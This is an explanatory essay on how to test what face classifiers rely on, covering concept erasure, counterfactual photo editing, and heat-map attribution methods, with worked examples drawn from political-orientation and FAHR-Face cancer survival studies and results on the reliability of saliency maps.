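An experiment on chest X-rays illustrates the problem, with a collapsed lung as the label and a chest tube as the property to erase. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE lowered the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 90.7% to 73.1%. A modified eraser, which equalises the averages for images with and without a tube separately within each lung class, lowered it only to 86.5% and hid the tube about equally well within those classes. Someone who used only LEACE could have attributed far too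 much of the classifier's performance to the tube.

The association between politics and head pose is much weaker. He and colleagues give an approximation for scores that follow bell curves of equal width. Let β be the share of liberals among people who face the camera minus their share among those who don't, and let Δ be the distance between liberals' and conservatives' average scores in standard deviations, for people in the same pose. After erasure, the two kinds of pair that differ in pose have the AUCs

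liberal facing the camera, conservative turned away: Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

liberal turned away, conservative facing the camera: Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2)

Suppose that a readout does not use pose and has an AUC of 71%, that each political group and each pose makes up half the sample, and that β is 0.16. Pose alone would then rank 58% of pairs correctly, as head orientation did on Facebook. Erasing pose would lower the readout's AUC to about 70.5%, a false drop of only half a point caused by pose's association with politics.

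Pose may also correlate with smiling, lighting or camera height, so erasing it would partly remove those cues too, even if the erasing is done within each political group. One remedy is to fit the eraser on pictures in which only the pose varies, such as the laser-scanned heads that Hill and colleagues rendered from five angles. The difference between the averages would then reflect only the turning of the head, though an eraser fitted on rendered heads might work less well on holiday snapshots.

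### Editing the photograph

The more direct test is to change the face in the picture and run the whole classifier again. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, did this for a classifier that detects smiles. They used a generative adversarial network, which learns to turn lists of random numbers, called latent codes, into realistic images. For each attribute, such as heavy make-up, they estimated the latent codes of 800 celebrity photographs with it and 800 without, and fitted a linear classifier to separate them. Moving a code at right angles to the classifier's boundary adds or removes the attribute. The effect on the smile score is

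S = average of f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))

where z is now a latent code, d is the attribute's direction, G is the image generator and f is the smile classifier.

Denton and colleagues changed the apparent age, hair colour, stubble and make-up of faces in images. These changes altered a smile classifier's scores and reversed some of its predictions, although the mouths looked nearly the same to the researchers. Scores that began between 0.3 and 0.7 moved more. Averaging the signed changes can hide an effect, because increases for some faces may cancel decreases for others, so the researchers suggest also reporting the average absolute change.

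This method is weak because an edit may change more than intended. The attribute directions come from a linear classifier, so they can include correlated attributes, just as a probe's weights can. Adding make-up often changed the hair too, and the smile classifier might have responded to the hair. The researchers checked the pictures themselves but left systematic tests with human raters to future work.

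Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. They adjusted each direction of change to reduce side effects on other attributes. Five people then rated each attribute of every picture, and the analysis used these ratings rather than the attributes the generator was supposed to produce. The project needed about 520,000 ratings, including those for the 5,000 faces used to find the directions.

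On portraits of members of parliament, two gender classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. But in the experiment with generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while hair length, facial hair, make-up and age all mattered. Hair length was correlated with skin colour in the portraits, so errors on short-haired women could look like an effect of skin colour. The result applies only to these two classifiers, which the researchers trained themselves. They did not run the experiment on the commercial systems from the original study of the portraits.

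Human ratings can be used to correct only for side effects that somebody thought to rate. The generator sometimes added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, and the ratings included beards. It also tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female, but Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed this only after collecting the ratings. The earrings could have helped the classifiers recognise those faces as women, hiding some errors they would otherwise have made.

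Other researchers have tried to make the edits more precise. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) models how attributes influence one another as well as how they produce the image. It found that a classifier of attractiveness was biased with respect to pale skin but not necklaces. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) uses automatic masks to confine each edit to the relevant part of the picture. This works well for glasses but less well for turning a head, which changes almost the whole face. *CounterFace* (2024), a set of generated faces for testing face recognition, uses models that process both images and text to check whether each edit worked. It records only whether the attribute is present, not how strong it is, and the checking models can be biased too.

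### An experiment on the political classifier

To find out how much of Kosinski's 73% comes from pose and expression, a researcher could keep his network and readout fixed and collect labelled pictures of people who played no part in fitting the readout. A face generator would then produce three versions of each picture:

- **The person's own pose and expression.** This version should look like the original, so any loss of accuracy comes from the generator. It serves the same purpose as removing random directions in an erasure test.
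- **One common pose and expression for everybody.** The fall in AUC from the first version measures how much accuracy depends on differences in pose and expression.
- **The person's pose and expression on one standard face.** If the readout ignores both, its AUC will be 50%. The 59% that Kosinski reached with measured features gives a benchmark.

Standardising pose and expression would be expected to lower the AUC only slightly. Assuming the readout's cues are independent, the AUC would fall from 73% to about 72% if pose and expression supply 14% of the squared separation, the share that Kosinski's measured features could account for. It would fall to about 69% if they supply 32%, a generous estimate that corrects for measurement error and includes smiling. With 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, the standard error of an AUC near 73% is about one point. Scoring the same people twice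 cancels some of this error, but a reliable answer would probably need many thousands of pictures. Kosinski's Facebook sample would be large enough, but he kept the images private.

Raters would have to check whether the generator had also changed age, make-up, lighting or the apparent shape of the face. A stronger check would use real photographs of volunteers with their heads level and turned, and with blank and smiling faces, taken with the same camera and lighting. If the generator worked well, editing one of these photographs would change the readout's score by about as much as the real change of pose or expression did.

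Neither Kosinski, in his two political studies, nor Rasmussen and colleagues ran this experiment. Denton and colleagues edited faces, but to test a smile classifier. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested gender classifiers and rated expression but did not deliberately vary it. Leuner's test with posed photographs comes closest, but it concerned sexual orientation and changed camera angle and grooming together.

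## What does a heat map of important pixels tell us?

A researcher has to think of head pose before erasing it from a descriptor or editing it in a photograph. Feature attribution doesn't require guessing a feature first. It scores each input, usually each pixel or region, by how much it contributed to one prediction, and a heat map shows these scores as colours over the picture. Grad-CAM, one such method, highlighted the shirt collars of Danish candidates. A collar is easy to identify this way because it is a single object in a single place, and anyone who looks at the bright spot can name it.

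### Five ways to compute a map

The main methods differ in what they calculate, and a classifier with only two inputs is enough to compare them. Let x₁ be a signal from the nose and x₂ a signal from the chin. Each equals 1 in the photograph and 0 if the region is blank. The classifier multiplies them:

f = x₁ · x₂

The photograph, (1, 1), scores 1. The baseline is a blank picture, (0, 0), which scores 0. A picture with only a nose or only a chin also scores 0.

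**Masking** covers one region at a time and records how far the score falls. Covering the nose turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) and lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the nose gets 1. The chin also gets 1. These values add up to 2, although the classifier's output was 1, because each region gets the full drop in score. Masking a real photograph, as Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang did with their laboratory portraits, requires running the classifier once for each covered square.

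**Plain gradients** measure how fast the score would change if an input changed very slightly. For the product, the slope for the nose is x₂ and the slope for the chin is x₁, so both equal 1 at (1, 1). Raising the nose signal from 1 to 1.01 raises the score by 0.01. One backward pass, the procedure already used in training, calculates the slopes for every pixel at once, so gradients take much less computation than masking. But when a score has levelled off near its maximum, its slope is close to zero, even for a region whose removal would lower the score.

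**Grad-CAM** works on a late layer of a convolutional network, a type that includes the ResNet-50 and VGG-16 networks in the political studies. Such a network slides small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a coarse grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. In ResNet-50 the last layer has 2,048 grids of 7 by 7. Grad-CAM gives each grid k a weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

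aₖ = average over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ aₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the score and Aₖ(i, j) is the number at position (i, j) in grid k. Suppose the example has two positions, nose and chin. The nose filter's grid is (1, 0), the chin filter's grid is (0, 1), and the score is the product of the two grids' totals. The slope for every number in the nose grid is then the total of the chin grid, which is 1, and the slope for every number in the chin grid is the total of the nose grid, which is also 1. Both weights are therefore 1, and the map is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). Software then enlarges this coarse map to the size of the photograph.

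**Integrated gradients** add up slopes along the way from the baseline to the photograph, which avoids the problem of a score that has levelled off. For input i, with photograph x and baseline x′,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the example, the picture at stage t is (t, t), so the face fades in from black. The slope for the nose is t, which averages ½ between 0 and 1. Multiplying this by the change in the nose signal, which is 1, gives the nose ½, and the chin also gets ½. The two values now add up to 1, the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. This equality holds for any smooth classifier. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at a few dozen stages.

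**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the regions to a blank picture one after another and crediting each with the change it causes. If the nose comes first, it adds nothing and the chin then adds 1. If the chin comes first, the nose adds 1. Averaged over both orders, each gets ½. For n regions the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

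where S runs through every set of the other regions, |S| is the number of regions in it, and f(S) is the score when only those regions are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. A picture cut into 49 regions has about 563 trillion possible sets, so programs usually estimate the values from a random sample.

### Two bright places instead of one relation

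A second classifier, g = (x₁ + x₂)/2, averages the two signals instead of multiplying them. It also scores the photograph 1 and the blank picture 0.

| Method | Product: nose, chin | Average: nose, chin |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Plain gradients | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Grad-CAM | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are the same for both classifiers. The other methods give different scores for each classifier, but heat maps usually use the brightest colour for the highest score in the picture, which hides the difference. All ten maps then show a nose and a chin of equal brightness.

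The classifiers nevertheless behave differently. If a scarf hides the chin, the product falls to 0 and the average only to ½. Someone who had seen only the map could not predict which would happen. Prediction is a good test of an explanation because a person can find a map convincing without learning anything about what the classifier will do next.

Masking can reveal the difference if the researcher also covers both regions together. The interaction between them is

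f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(0, 0)

which equals 1 for the product and 0 for the average. With 49 regions there are 1,176 pairs to test and 18,424 triples, so this quickly becomes laborious, and the result is no longer something one can paint over a face. It also leaves open how the two regions work together. An interaction between nose and chin could come from the distance between them, from a difference in colour, or from a check that both are in focus.

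A heat map can mislead viewers when the feature is a distance. Suppose a classifier depends only on how far the tip of the nose is from the chin. Its map would probably mark the edges of the nose and chin, because changes there alter where each appears to be. The skin between them could stay dark, since a mole on the upper lip doesn't change the distance. A viewer might well conclude that the classifier uses the shapes of the nose and chin. To find the actual feature, someone would have to move the chin a few pixels down without changing its appearance.

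The features suspected in the face studies are often of this kind. Lower-face size, for example, depends partly on the distance between the pupils, so the map for a classifier that used it could be bright around the eyes even though the eyes themselves didn't matter. Camera height alters the chin, nose and forehead together, so the map for a classifier that responded to it could have three bright regions without showing that camera height was the cause.

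### A face photograph and the risk of dying

Researchers and journalists have both used such maps in discussing FAHR-Face, a network from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham. Haugg, Lee and colleagues described the network in a 2025 preprint, *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*. *The Lancet Digital Health* published a study of it on 19 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Your Selfie Could Soon Sit in Your Medical Record*.

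The network was first trained to reconstruct faces in 40.6 million photographs of about two million people, with three-quarters of each picture removed. Two copies were then trained further. FAHR-FaceAge estimates how old a person looks, and FAHR-FaceSurvival ranks cancer patients by their risk of dying. The survival model was trained on 34,389 patients who had come for radiotherapy. Training compared pairs in which one patient had died and the other was known to have lived longer, and adjusted the model's weights to give the first a higher score.

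On 3,822 other patients from the same hospitals, the survival model had a concordance index of 0.72. This index is the counterpart of AUC for survival times, and it means the model correctly ranked 72% of the pairs in which one patient is known to have died sooner. Of the 122 patients with the highest scores, 64 (52%) died within 90 days, as IBTimes Australia's *AI Model Trained on 40 Million Faces Predicts Cancer Mortality Risk* reports, compared with about 2% of the 975 with the lowest. The high-risk patients scored between 0.9 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were about 3% of the sample, although PhillyVoice (2026), a news site in Philadelphia, describes them as the highest 10% of scores.

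Press accounts also differ on what the maps mark. PhillyVoice links the survival model to the creases that run from the nose to the mouth and those around the eyes. In the preprint, the survival model's map is brightest below the eyes and on the bridge of the nose, while the age model's map highlights the forehead, the temples and the creases beside the mouth. Raymond Mak, a radiation oncologist and one of the study's senior authors, describes the same split in KSL's *How a photo of a person's face could help predict whether they'll survive cancer treatment*, so PhillyVoice seems to have mixed up the two models.

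### How the team made its maps

Haugg and colleagues drew their heat map from the network's attention weights instead of using one of the five methods above. FAHR-Face is a vision transformer, which cuts the photograph into square patches and describes each with a list of numbers. Another list collects information from the patches, and the final score is a weighted sum of that list's 768 entries. In every layer, the network calculates attention weights, which set how much each patch contributes to this list. Each layer has several parallel sets of these weights. The researchers averaged the sets in the last layer and drew the result over the face.

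An attention weight describes how much of a patch goes into the mixture, which isn't the same as its effect on the score. Take two invented patches, one under the eye with an attention weight of 0.8 and one on the chin with 0.2. Suppose that the contents of the eye patch are worth 0 to the final weighted sum and those of the chin patch are worth 5. Leaving out the steps that follow in a real network, the score is

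0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1

All of the estimated risk comes from the chin, yet the attention map is four times brighter under the eye. Earlier layers also pass information between patches, so by the last layer the list of numbers for the eye patch may contain information about other parts of the face. And because attention weights are never negative, a region that lowers the estimated risk looks the same on the map as one that raises it.

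The maps are also coarse. Each photograph measures 112 by 112 pixels and is divided into patches of 16 by 16, which makes a 7 by 7 grid. If the photograph covers about 14 centimetres of face, each cell is two centimetres wide, enough to hold a lower eyelid, a tear trough and part of a cheek. The smooth contours in the published images come from enlarging these 49 values. The main maps are averages over all 3,822 patients, so two bright areas could mean that both matter in every face, or that one matters in half of the faces and the other in the rest.

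Comparing the two models' maps is more informative than looking at either map alone. Both models started from the same network, and the researchers drew both maps from the same patients, so the difference must have arisen in the further training. It might reflect the training photographs as well as the task, since the age model learned from public pictures, many showing celebrities, and the survival model learned from hospital photographs.

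Haugg and colleagues take the different regions as evidence that the models use different information, and support this with two numbers. The first is a correlation of only 0.21 between the survival score and the gap between estimated and actual age. Subtracting actual age removes much of what the two models would be expected to share, since the survival model also gives older patients higher scores. The second is the similarity of the two models' lists of 768 numbers for the same patient, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, which has a median of −0.018. Two unrelated sets of axes would also give a cosine near zero, even if both lists held the same information. The models' shared starting point makes unrelated axes less likely, but the cosine alone can't rule them out. A better argument is that each score still helped to predict survival when the researchers put both into one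 statistical model of the Dutch patients used as an outside test.

### From where to what

Even if better maps confirmed that the area under the eyes matters to the survival model, it would still be unclear what the model responds to there. Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who was not involved in the study, told the *Washington Post*, as quoted by PhillyVoice, that "we don't yet know what physiological features in those regions are carrying the signal".

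A heat map can show the same bright spot for two classifiers that use different features. Suppose two pixels have brightness 0.75 and 0.25. One classifier adds the two values, which measures how light the skin is. Another doubles the difference between them, which detects an edge, such as a crease. Both scores are 1, and covering both pixels with black lowers either score to 0, so a map that scores whole regions looks the same for both classifiers. If the light in the room improves and each pixel gains 0.1, the first score rises to 1.2 and the second stays at 1. A map with a separate score for each pixel could reveal the difference between the classifiers in this small example, but each cell in the FAHR-Face maps covers 256 pixels.

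For a cancer patient, the bright area could reflect several things:

- **Colour.** The skin may be dark or pale. During training, a program randomly changed the brightness and colours of most pictures, which should discourage the model from relying on overall skin tone. But it changed the whole picture at once, so a dark ring would still stand out against the cheek.
- **Texture.** At 112 pixels across 14 centimetres, a pixel covers more than a millimetre. The finest wrinkles are probably lost, while deeper creases remain.
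- **Shape.** Weight loss can hollow out the area around the eyes and make the bridge of the nose more prominent.
- **Swelling.** Some medicines, including steroids, make the face puffy, so the model could be detecting a treatment.
- **Glasses.** They sit on the bridge of the nose and their rims often cross the area below the eyes. The researchers excluded pictures in which sunglasses hid much of the face, but mention no such rule for ordinary glasses.

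These possibilities have very different medical meanings. Saria points out that knowing the features would help determine whether the model has found a new sign of disease or measures visible illness that doctors already recognise. The preprint contains some evidence that the score partly reflects illness doctors already recognise. The median score was 0.43 for patients whose cancer had spread and 0.24 for those whose cancer had not. Each rise of 0.1 in the score went with a 32% higher death rate, but this fell to 17% after the researchers adjusted for age, type of cancer, the aim of the treatment and other facts from the patient's record. Much of the signal therefore overlaps with what the hospital already knew. The rest could still be something that an experienced doctor would notice on seeing the patient. Miroslaw Bober of the University of Surrey notes, in comments reported by IBTimes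 UK, that the study didn't measure doctors' own assessments of their patients' general health.

The maps can't show whether the survival model uses race either. Emma Pierson of the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Washington Post* that any model trained on faces implicitly includes race in its predictions. The map would highlight the skin below the eyes whether the model inferred race from it or detected exhaustion there.

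Mak told KSL that the algorithms might be replicating the wisdom of Hippocrates, who listed among the signs of approaching death "the nose sharp, the eyes sunken, the temples fallen in". The match with the bright regions is striking but loose, because Hippocrates described shapes and the maps show only locations. The temples also come from the age model's map, so the survival model's own map matches only two of the three signs. Anyone who looks at a bright region with a list of possible causes in mind will probably find one that fits.

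Pairs of photographs of the same person, with one thing changed, come closer to showing what a model uses. Haugg and colleagues have such pairs for the age model, whose map marks the creases between nose and mouth. Smiling deepens these creases, so if the model's estimates simply rose with crease depth, they should be considerably higher when people smile. Across 200 people, the average estimate changed by only 0.8 years between a neutral face and a smile. Individual estimates moved by 2.2 years on average, some up and some down, so expression does affect the estimates, but not in the simple way the map might suggest. The model may have learned to discount smiles, or it may use something else in the same area, such as sagging cheeks.

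The results for cosmetic surgery are harder to interpret. Nose correction raised the estimated age by 1.1 years on average, although the researchers don't list the nose among the regions marked on the age model's map. Facelifts, which tighten the lower face, lowered it by 0.4 years, not a significant change. If the spreads given in the preprint are standard deviations, the plausible range for the average change is about 0.5 to 1.7 years for nose correction and −1.5 to 0.7 years for facelifts. A facelift could therefore change the estimate as much as nose correction does, and 96 pairs of pictures were too few to tell. The pairs also came from various websites, so lighting and make-up may have changed along with the face.

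For the survival model, the equivalent test would be to photograph patients twice in the same light, with and without glasses, or with and without make-up that hides only dark rings. Doctors could also help test whether the maps are useful. According to HotNews.ro's *Ce poate dezvălui o simplă fotografie a feței despre riscul de deces*, a Romanian report on the study, doctors judged the life expectancy of palliative patients better when they had results from FaceAge, the team's earlier model. That is a benefit of the estimated age. To measure the benefit of a map, researchers could give one group of doctors the scores alone and another the scores with the maps, then ask both to predict how the score changes when a patient takes off her glasses.

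## How far can feature attributions be trusted?

A doctor might use a heat map to predict how a model's risk score will change if the patient takes off her glasses. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that inferring a model's behaviour from attributions in this way can be no better than random guessing for a large family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values.

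### Two functions with one attribution

Methods in this family are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the average score of some chosen baseline inputs:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the baselines

If the only baseline is a black picture, the average is simply that picture's score.

Linearity matters for classifiers that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature, such as f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂). A linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole classifier. Together with completeness, this leaves only one possible answer:

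φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baselines

The attribution therefore depends on the function's value at the photograph and its average over the baselines, not on how the function behaves on images slightly different from the photograph, which is what the doctor wants to know.

One input is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the photograph 1, and compare two classifiers:

| Input | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
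|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g(x) = 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 |

Both classifiers score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the photograph, so every complete method assigns the input an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in the input raises the first classifier's score and lowers the second's. If the input were the brightness of the skin below the eyes, the two classifiers would have the same heat map, even though slightly brighter skin would raise one score and lower the other.

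The proof extends this to many features. It takes a small range around the photograph's value of one feature and defines two functions, one rising and one falling within that range, that are equal at the photograph's value. Outside the range, it shapes the functions so that their averages over the baselines are equal. Two classifiers that differ only in which of these functions they use for that feature have identical heat maps.

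Any rule that predicts "rises" or "falls" from the heat map must predict "rises" with the same probability p for both classifiers, so it is right with probability p for one and 1 − p for the other. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

The argument requires some of the baselines to lie outside the small range, so that there is room to adjust the averages. It also requires the set of possible classifiers to include both functions. Neural networks easily meet this second condition, but weighted sums do not. A weighted sum's attribution for each input is the weight times the distance from the baseline, so anyone who knows that distance can work out the weight. The theorem therefore does not apply to attributions that divide the weighted sum in Kosinski's readout among the 2,048 entries of the descriptor. But those entries have no names, and the network that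 computes them from the pixels is not a weighted sum.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like g rather than f. Someone with good reason to believe that a score only rises or only falls as a feature increases could still learn the direction from an attribution.

### State the question, then run the classifier

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to three common tasks, including predicting a model's behaviour near a particular input, as in the example, and finding spurious features, which are inputs that a model relies on although they have no real connection to the label. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays level. The attribution at 1 is again 1, although small changes there don't affect the score. The function x − x² has the opposite problem, because its attribution at 1 is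 0 although the score is falling there.

The third task is recourse, which means finding a change that would turn a refusal into an acceptance. This is harder still if similar people should also get similar explanations. Suppose a classifier accepts values of 1 or more and values of −1 or less, and an applicant can change her value by at most 1. At 0.01 she has to raise it, and at −0.01 she has to lower it. An attribution that points her the right way must either change abruptly between these two nearly identical applicants or be too small to help either of them.

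The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. At the photograph, the slopes of f and g are 1 and −1, which correctly predict the effect of a very small change but are less reliable for large ones. Since the slope of g is negative, lowering the input should raise the score. Lowering it to 0.9 does, but lowering it to 0.25 reduces the score to 0.63. Masking and Grad-CAM are not complete either, so this proof doesn't apply to them, though they may still fail for other reasons.

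Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then running the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs. They report that this can outperform many more complex attribution methods. In the example, running the model at 0.9 and 1.1 is enough to tell f from g over that range. Denton and colleagues did much the same for smiles when they edited make-up and hair in photographs and recorded the change in score.

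This is good advice, but following it removes the main reason to use heat maps in the face studies, where nobody knows which feature to change.

### Compared with what?

An attribution also depends on the baseline, and there is rarely an obvious choice. For the function g, if we change only the baseline, the attribution at the photograph is 1 with a baseline of 0, 0 with a baseline of 0.5, and −0.125 with a baseline of 0.75.

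A black image is a common but odd baseline for faces. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by its distance from the baseline, so black pixels get zero attribution when the baseline is black. A classifier could depend heavily on black eyebrows and the map would leave them blank. A white baseline would give the eyebrows a large attribution but white teeth none. Using many real faces as baselines and averaging the attributions avoids the artificial black image, but the map then depends on which faces are used.

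A black or grey rectangle is also unlike anything in most training data, so a network's response to it may have little to do with the missing feature. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address this by training their model to fill in hidden words, which teaches it to recognise a hidden word as missing information. Removing a word to measure its effect then gives the model a familiar kind of input. Most face classifiers have not been trained on images with parts hidden in this way.

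### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Even a map with a sensible baseline could be nearly independent of the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways. ("Saliency map" is another name for a heat map.)

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested attribution maps by replacing the trained weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects, with random numbers. The test replaced the weights in 17 steps, from the output towards the input, and drew new maps after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that explained how the trained network recognised a bird should change.

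In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained smaller networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new pictures, so their maps should look different from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the random-weights test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed when the weights were random. Guided backpropagation is a version of gradients that discards negative slopes at each rectifier on the way back through the network. The maps from both failed methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any classifier.

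With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird was still visible after several steps, although many of the values had changed sign. The outline remains because the method multiplies slopes by pixel values. For example, if four pixels in a row have brightness 0, 1, 1 and 0 and slopes 5, 8, 3 and 1, the products are 0, 8, 3 and 0. If random weights change the slopes to −4, −7, 2 and 9, the products are 0, −7, 2 and 0. A map that shows only the size of each value highlights the same two pixels both times, because they are the only bright ones.

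Not all the attribution methods used in the face studies would pass this test. Rasmussen and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which passed. Kosinski and colleagues used masking, which reruns the classifier for every square, so its results depend on the classifier's weights. But the attention maps of the cancer survival model would fail at the first step. The network computes its attention weights before the final weighted sum of 768 numbers, so randomizing the weights in that sum would change every patient's score but leave the maps unchanged.

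### Is the randomisation test fair?

Later work criticised the randomisation test as well as the maps. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that coarse maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, look similar before and after randomisation partly because of their low resolution. A similarity score can therefore penalise a method for producing low-resolution maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that in the original experiments, some numerical measures registered a change in maps that looked almost the same. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on how one compares the maps.

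*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises the more serious objection that features of the task may have confounded the results. If a picture contains a single bird, a map of the bird's outline looks plausible whatever network produced it. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The trained network's maps marked the relevant object, while the other networks' maps marked other regions too. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, as did plain gradients. The paper accepts that a map must depend on the model, but concludes that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

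A method can also be designed to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes a map for every class, compares the maps at each pixel, and removes pixels that matter less to the chosen class than to another. This eliminated much of the bird's outline after randomisation. The maps become more sensitive to the network, but that alone doesn't make them correct. A program that drew random dots determined by the network's weights would also pass, because its output would change completely whenever the weights did.

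Researchers still use the test but claim less for it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) used it only as a supplementary diagnostic for a new attribution method, randomising the last three layers of a VGG-16 network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review with a checklist for reporting attributions, treats both of the 2018 tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task.

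The review also describes insertion curves, which come closer to testing whether a map is right. A program starts with a blurred picture, restores the regions in order from highest attribution to lowest, and records the score after each one. If the regions with high attribution are the ones that matter, the score should rise quickly. For the two-region classifiers of the previous section, the curve would go 0, 0, 1 for the product of nose and chin and 0, ½, 1 for their average. The curves can therefore show a difference between the classifiers that the maps did not, though half-restored faces are again unlike the images the classifiers were trained on.

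### Finding what nobody has pointed out

These tests don't show whether a heat map can reveal an unsuspected feature, which is what the face studies need it to do. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks whose faults they had created themselves. The networks estimated age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis from X-rays of knees, or recognised breeds of dog.

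The researchers created a fault by adding a signal (a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background) to all training pictures of one class. They then added the signal to new pictures from other classes, and counted the network as relying on it if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the marked class. In the normal network they used for comparison, fewer than 10% switched.

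The table gives the similarity between pairs of maps in the experiments with the tag. As a rule of thumb, the researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Comparison | Hands, plain gradients | Hands, integrated gradients | Dogs, plain gradients | Dogs, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the tag: its map against one marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
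| Network ignores the tag: its map against one marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| No tag in the picture: maps of the two networks against each other | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network ignored it. For dogs, plain gradients marked the tag slightly more strongly in the network that ignored it. This may be because a tag has sharp edges, which many maps pick out anyway. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, which has no single bright object to mark.

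Despite the low figures in the last row, a person may not be able to detect the fault from a heat map when the picture has no tag. Someone checking a network normally has only that network's map, with no map from a healthy network to compare it with. Two healthy networks trained separately might also produce maps that differ this much.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. Others saw TCAV scores, which measure how much user-chosen concepts affect the output, or the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions.

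| Median rating of the faulty network | Not told about possible faults | Told about possible faults |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Heat maps made people somewhat less enthusiastic about the faulty network, but their median rating was still 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who had TCAV scores and knew which faults to look for rejected the network. TCAV requires a named concept, so this success again involved a signal somebody had already thought of.

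Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to these similarity measures. They constructed ideal heat maps that highlighted only a spurious stripe when a network used it, and compared them with maps of pure noise. On the measure for pictures without the stripe, where a low score is good, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996. Because this measure barely separates perfect explanations from noise, poor scores on it are weak evidence that real explanations fail.

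Researchers have proposed giving attribution maps to another classifier instead of to a person. For each kind of signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, all on images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using integrated-gradient maps from 70 networks in each group, and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 in each.

| Signal added to one class | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
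|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% correct | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 72% | 98.7% |

For the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even with pictures that contained no signal and came from unaffected classes. To a person, the heat maps for these pictures showed no obvious sign of a fault. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that heat maps often contain far more information about a network's reliance on a signal than people can see.

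This weakens the claim that the maps are uninformative, but it doesn't show that they can be used to discover features. The classifier learned from 140 networks whose faults the researchers had designed. To do the same for political orientation, someone would need networks known to use the feature they were looking for, so they would have to have found it already. The shapes are also much simpler than faces.

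### Maps that mislead on purpose

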